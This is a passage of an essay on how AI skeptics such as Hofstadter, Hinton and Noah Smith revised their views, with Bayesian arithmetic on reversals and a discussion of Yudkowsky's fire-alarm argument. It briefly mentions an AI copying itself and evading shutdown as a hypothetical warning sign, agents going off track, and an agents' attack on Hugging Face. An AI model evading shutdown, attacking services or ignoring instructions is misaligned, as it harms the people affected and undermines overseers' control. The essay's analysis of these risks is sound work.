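Hofstadter does better, because he could support his revised view of chess by pointing to how Deep Blue worked, a reason that even someone who hadn't heard the result could have accepted. He also named other things that would be hard for machines, and EMI soon provided evidence against one of them, music. EMI's method was as simple and well understood as Deep Blue's, so by the same reasoning he should have concluded that imitating Chopin doesn't require a soul. He considered this conclusion, and it horrified him. People usually evade a conclusion to feel more comfortable, but Hofstadter lectured about EMI for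 months and told audiences how much it had shaken him.

A skeptic may have a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of thinking, then Go, then translation, but they can't do this indefinitely without explaining why the tasks they choose keep turning out to be mechanical. Quine thought that people tend to change as few beliefs as they can, starting with the least central. If the belief that machines don't think is central to someone's worldview, they will reject one test after another to protect it, and each rejection will seem reasonable to them.

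### What one reversal shows

Suppose that a machine has just clearly met a skeptic's condition, and that we start out 50% sure that the condition was sincere. A sincere skeptic might have an 80% chance of publicly reversing within a year, since some will be busy or reluctant to speak. An insincere one might have a 30% chance of reversing in that year for some other reason, such as a friend's influence. If the skeptic does reverse, the probability that the condition was sincere becomes

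(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%.

These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that one reversal should raise our confidence moderately, and less if the skeptic's memory is the only record of the condition. Someone who reversed for another reason may well remember once asking for something that machines can now do. If we double the 30% to 60% to allow for this, our confidence falls to about 57%, barely above where we started. Hinton's joke test is evidence of this weaker kind.

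With the original numbers, not reversing is also informative. If a year passes and the skeptic says nothing, the probability of sincerity falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%.

LeCun kept his view after chatbots learned what happens to objects on a table when someone pushes it. But he hadn't promised to change his mind over that example, so 22% would be too harsh.

Interviews with converts can't tell us how many other skeptics were sincere, because of the selection effect. Imagine a hundred skeptics whose conditions machines have met. If 80 of them were sincere, the same numbers predict

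80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3 = 70

reversals. If only 20 were sincere, they predict

20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.3 = 40.

Reporters chose Hinton and Hofstadter because they had reversed. A reporter who wants five converts can find them among 40 as easily as among 70, so five such interviews are almost no evidence of whether 40 or 70 of the hundred skeptics reversed. If a researcher had instead picked five of the hundred at random beforehand and all five reversed, that would be strong evidence that most of the skeptics had meant what they said. The result would be about 16 times as likely if 70 reversed as if 40 did, because 0.7⁵ / 0.4⁵ ≈ 16.

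The obvious remedy is to record the skeptics' names and conditions in advance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people who survey machine learning researchers ask each one what would personally alarm them, and then follow up. In the 2023 forecasting project, 11 skeptics estimated how much various events would change their minds, but nobody seems to have followed up with them.

### Other reasons for changing

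Even when a skeptic changes their mind quickly, the condition they had set may have little to do with it. Hofstadter told Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified, so by 2023 he was partly saying in public what he had long said in private. But his views had also changed, since in 2014 he strongly doubted that machines would soon overtake people, and by 2023 part of him expected it within five years. His private fear makes it more likely that he meant what he said about the verse novel, because a person who already suspects they are wrong is probably readier to admit it when the evidence arrives.

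Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave his age and his change of mind among his reasons for leaving Google. Leaving let him speak more freely, which seems to explain why he became so outspoken. It doesn't explain his shorter timeline, because he had already given that to CBS News in March, while he still worked at Google. If he had merely been hiding an old opinion from his employer, we would expect him to have waited until he resigned.

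Hinton's example may have swayed Hofstadter, who brought it up himself, but Aaronson and Bengio had both acted before Hinton left Google. Such influence can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence. It is a problem only for the claim that meeting the stated condition caused the whole change.

Mood is harder to rule out. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes Hofstadter telling Kim that the subject depressed him "in a way that I haven't been depressed for a very long time". He described the depression as a result of his new beliefs, but depression can also make a bleak forecast seem more likely, and he may not have been able to tell how much each contributed to the other.

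Smith blamed his rabbit's illness for the gloomy tone of his February 2026 post, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. He explained on Noahpinion that he had always expected something posthuman to replace people eventually, and that his mood had only made this sound sadder. He said his growing fear of a catastrophe was a separate matter and attributed it to coding agents.

His numbers are less clear. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he put his p(doom) at about 10%. A few months earlier he had said 0.1%, but that figure covered only extinction, while the new one includes the collapse of civilization. He thought he would previously have given collapse perhaps 1%, so the tenfold increase in the title is about right. Yet when Shapira asked what he would have said a year earlier, he answered, "Well, probably about ten percent,"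 then explained that he meant if he had known what AI agents would be like. So even a willing convert, questioned in detail soon after changing his mind, had trouble saying how much his view had changed.

Smith had reached the 10% partly by questioning several AI models. Their estimates started at 1.5%, and he "managed to badger them" up to 10% by repeatedly asking them to consider more dangers. This is a poor method, because he would probably have got a lower number if he had kept raising reassuring points instead. He also cited a group of forecasters whose estimates clustered around 10%, which is a better reason for the figure.

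Smith told Shapira that he would lower his estimate of the risk if someone showed him that it was extremely hard to engineer a doomsday virus or to strip the safeguards from an AI agent. Both conditions are on record before anyone has met them, and they are more specific than anything he wrote in 2023.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to wait for a convincing sign at all. His essay begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student who was alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. If each member of a group of three had been just as likely to respond independently, at least one would have done so in

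1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of groups. In fact, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, a student responded only 10% of the time.

The usual explanation for why people in a group don't react to smoke is that each person sees that the others look calm and doesn't want to look foolish. Yudkowsky pointed out that seeing smoke seep under a door is a better reason to believe there is a fire than hearing an alarm. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. He predicted that nothing short of a working human-level AI would serve as a fire alarm for AI. There would be earlier signs, but people would always be able to dispute them.

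Yudkowsky based this partly on what leading researchers said would convince them. Some would believe that human-level AI was close when they could see how to build it with the tools they had. Others mentioned how hard their daily work was, but he replied that it always would be, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy. Researchers also said that current systems lacked common sense. He thought that by the time an AI seemed smart to them in conversation, human-level AI would already have arrived.

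At a conference where a panel of famous researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. These test whether a program knows what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

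Yudkowsky took the panel's silence to mean that its confidence did not come from any worked-out model of progress. That may be a little unfair, since it is much easier to judge that a goal is far off than to predict exactly how far the field will get in the near term. But his reading would help explain why clear conditions from Bengio or Aaronson are so hard to find. Most skeptics had probably never been asked to state any, and few had any ready.

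Much of what he predicted has happened. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several achievements that people had proposed as signs that human-level AI was imminent, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these, but there is still no general agreement that human-level AI is imminent. After ChatGPT, surveyed researchers shortened their timelines, but their median estimates of the danger did not change.

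People don't even agree on whether the same kind of event should make them more or less worried. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened many people who had been calm. Yet Smith had told Shapira a few months earlier that he became *less* worried when agents went off track. His greatest fear is a human who uses an obedient AI to kill everyone, and an AI that ignores instructions is less useful to such a person. He also expects small disasters to make companies and governments more careful.

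Yudkowsky was wrong, though, to expect that AI would seem smart in conversation too late to serve as a warning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed smart to Hinton, Hofstadter and Bengio years before most forecasters expect human-level AI. He also predicted that the heads of major AI groups would keep publishing articles against such worries until the end, but in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same statement about extinction as Hinton.

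That spring looks like the moment when someone respected stands up in the smoke-filled room. People who had kept quiet found it easier to speak, and Hofstadter may have been one of them. It wasn't an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because he required a sign that everyone knows and agrees on. But few alarms would meet that standard, and an alarm can be useful even if some people ignore it. His claim is also very hard to refute, since any event that leaves a few prominent people unconvinced counts in its favor.

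### Skeptics who asked for evidence of danger

Skeptics who did not change their minds in 2023 can reply that nobody had met their conditions, because they had asked for evidence of danger and the new models showed fluency. LeCun's question is whether intelligent machines will want to dominate anyone, and PaLM's explanation of a joke does not help answer it. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project can make this reply most convincingly, because their answers were on record. They had said that an AI that copied itself and evaded shutdown would raise their estimates about tenfold, but that a solution to a famous mathematical problem would hardly matter. They can therefore remain skeptical if a machine solves such a problem without contradicting what they said.

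Smith's history suggests that a skeptic's stated condition can be sincere. GPT-4 did not worry him, despite its fluency, because it could only talk. He became worried once models could act.

The defense works less well for people who never said what evidence of danger would look like, since they can claim afterwards to have been waiting for something else. It also doesn't cover LeCun's separate claims about what language models could never learn, which he has to defend as claims about ability.

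Even a sincere condition can be met too late to be useful. Etzioni asked for evidence in 2015 and later named some developments as "canaries", or early warnings that human-level AI was approaching. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that such warnings help only if they come well before human-level AI does, and other experts doubted that they would.

The problem is worse for a skeptic who waits for actual harm. Smith thinks people rarely understand a large danger until a small version of it has happened. In his example, the American authorities did not watch for people buying large amounts of fertilizer until Timothy McVeigh had made a bomb with it. Waiting is reasonable if AI's dangers also come in small versions first, but if the first serious failure is very large, even a sincere skeptic will change their mind too late to do much about it.
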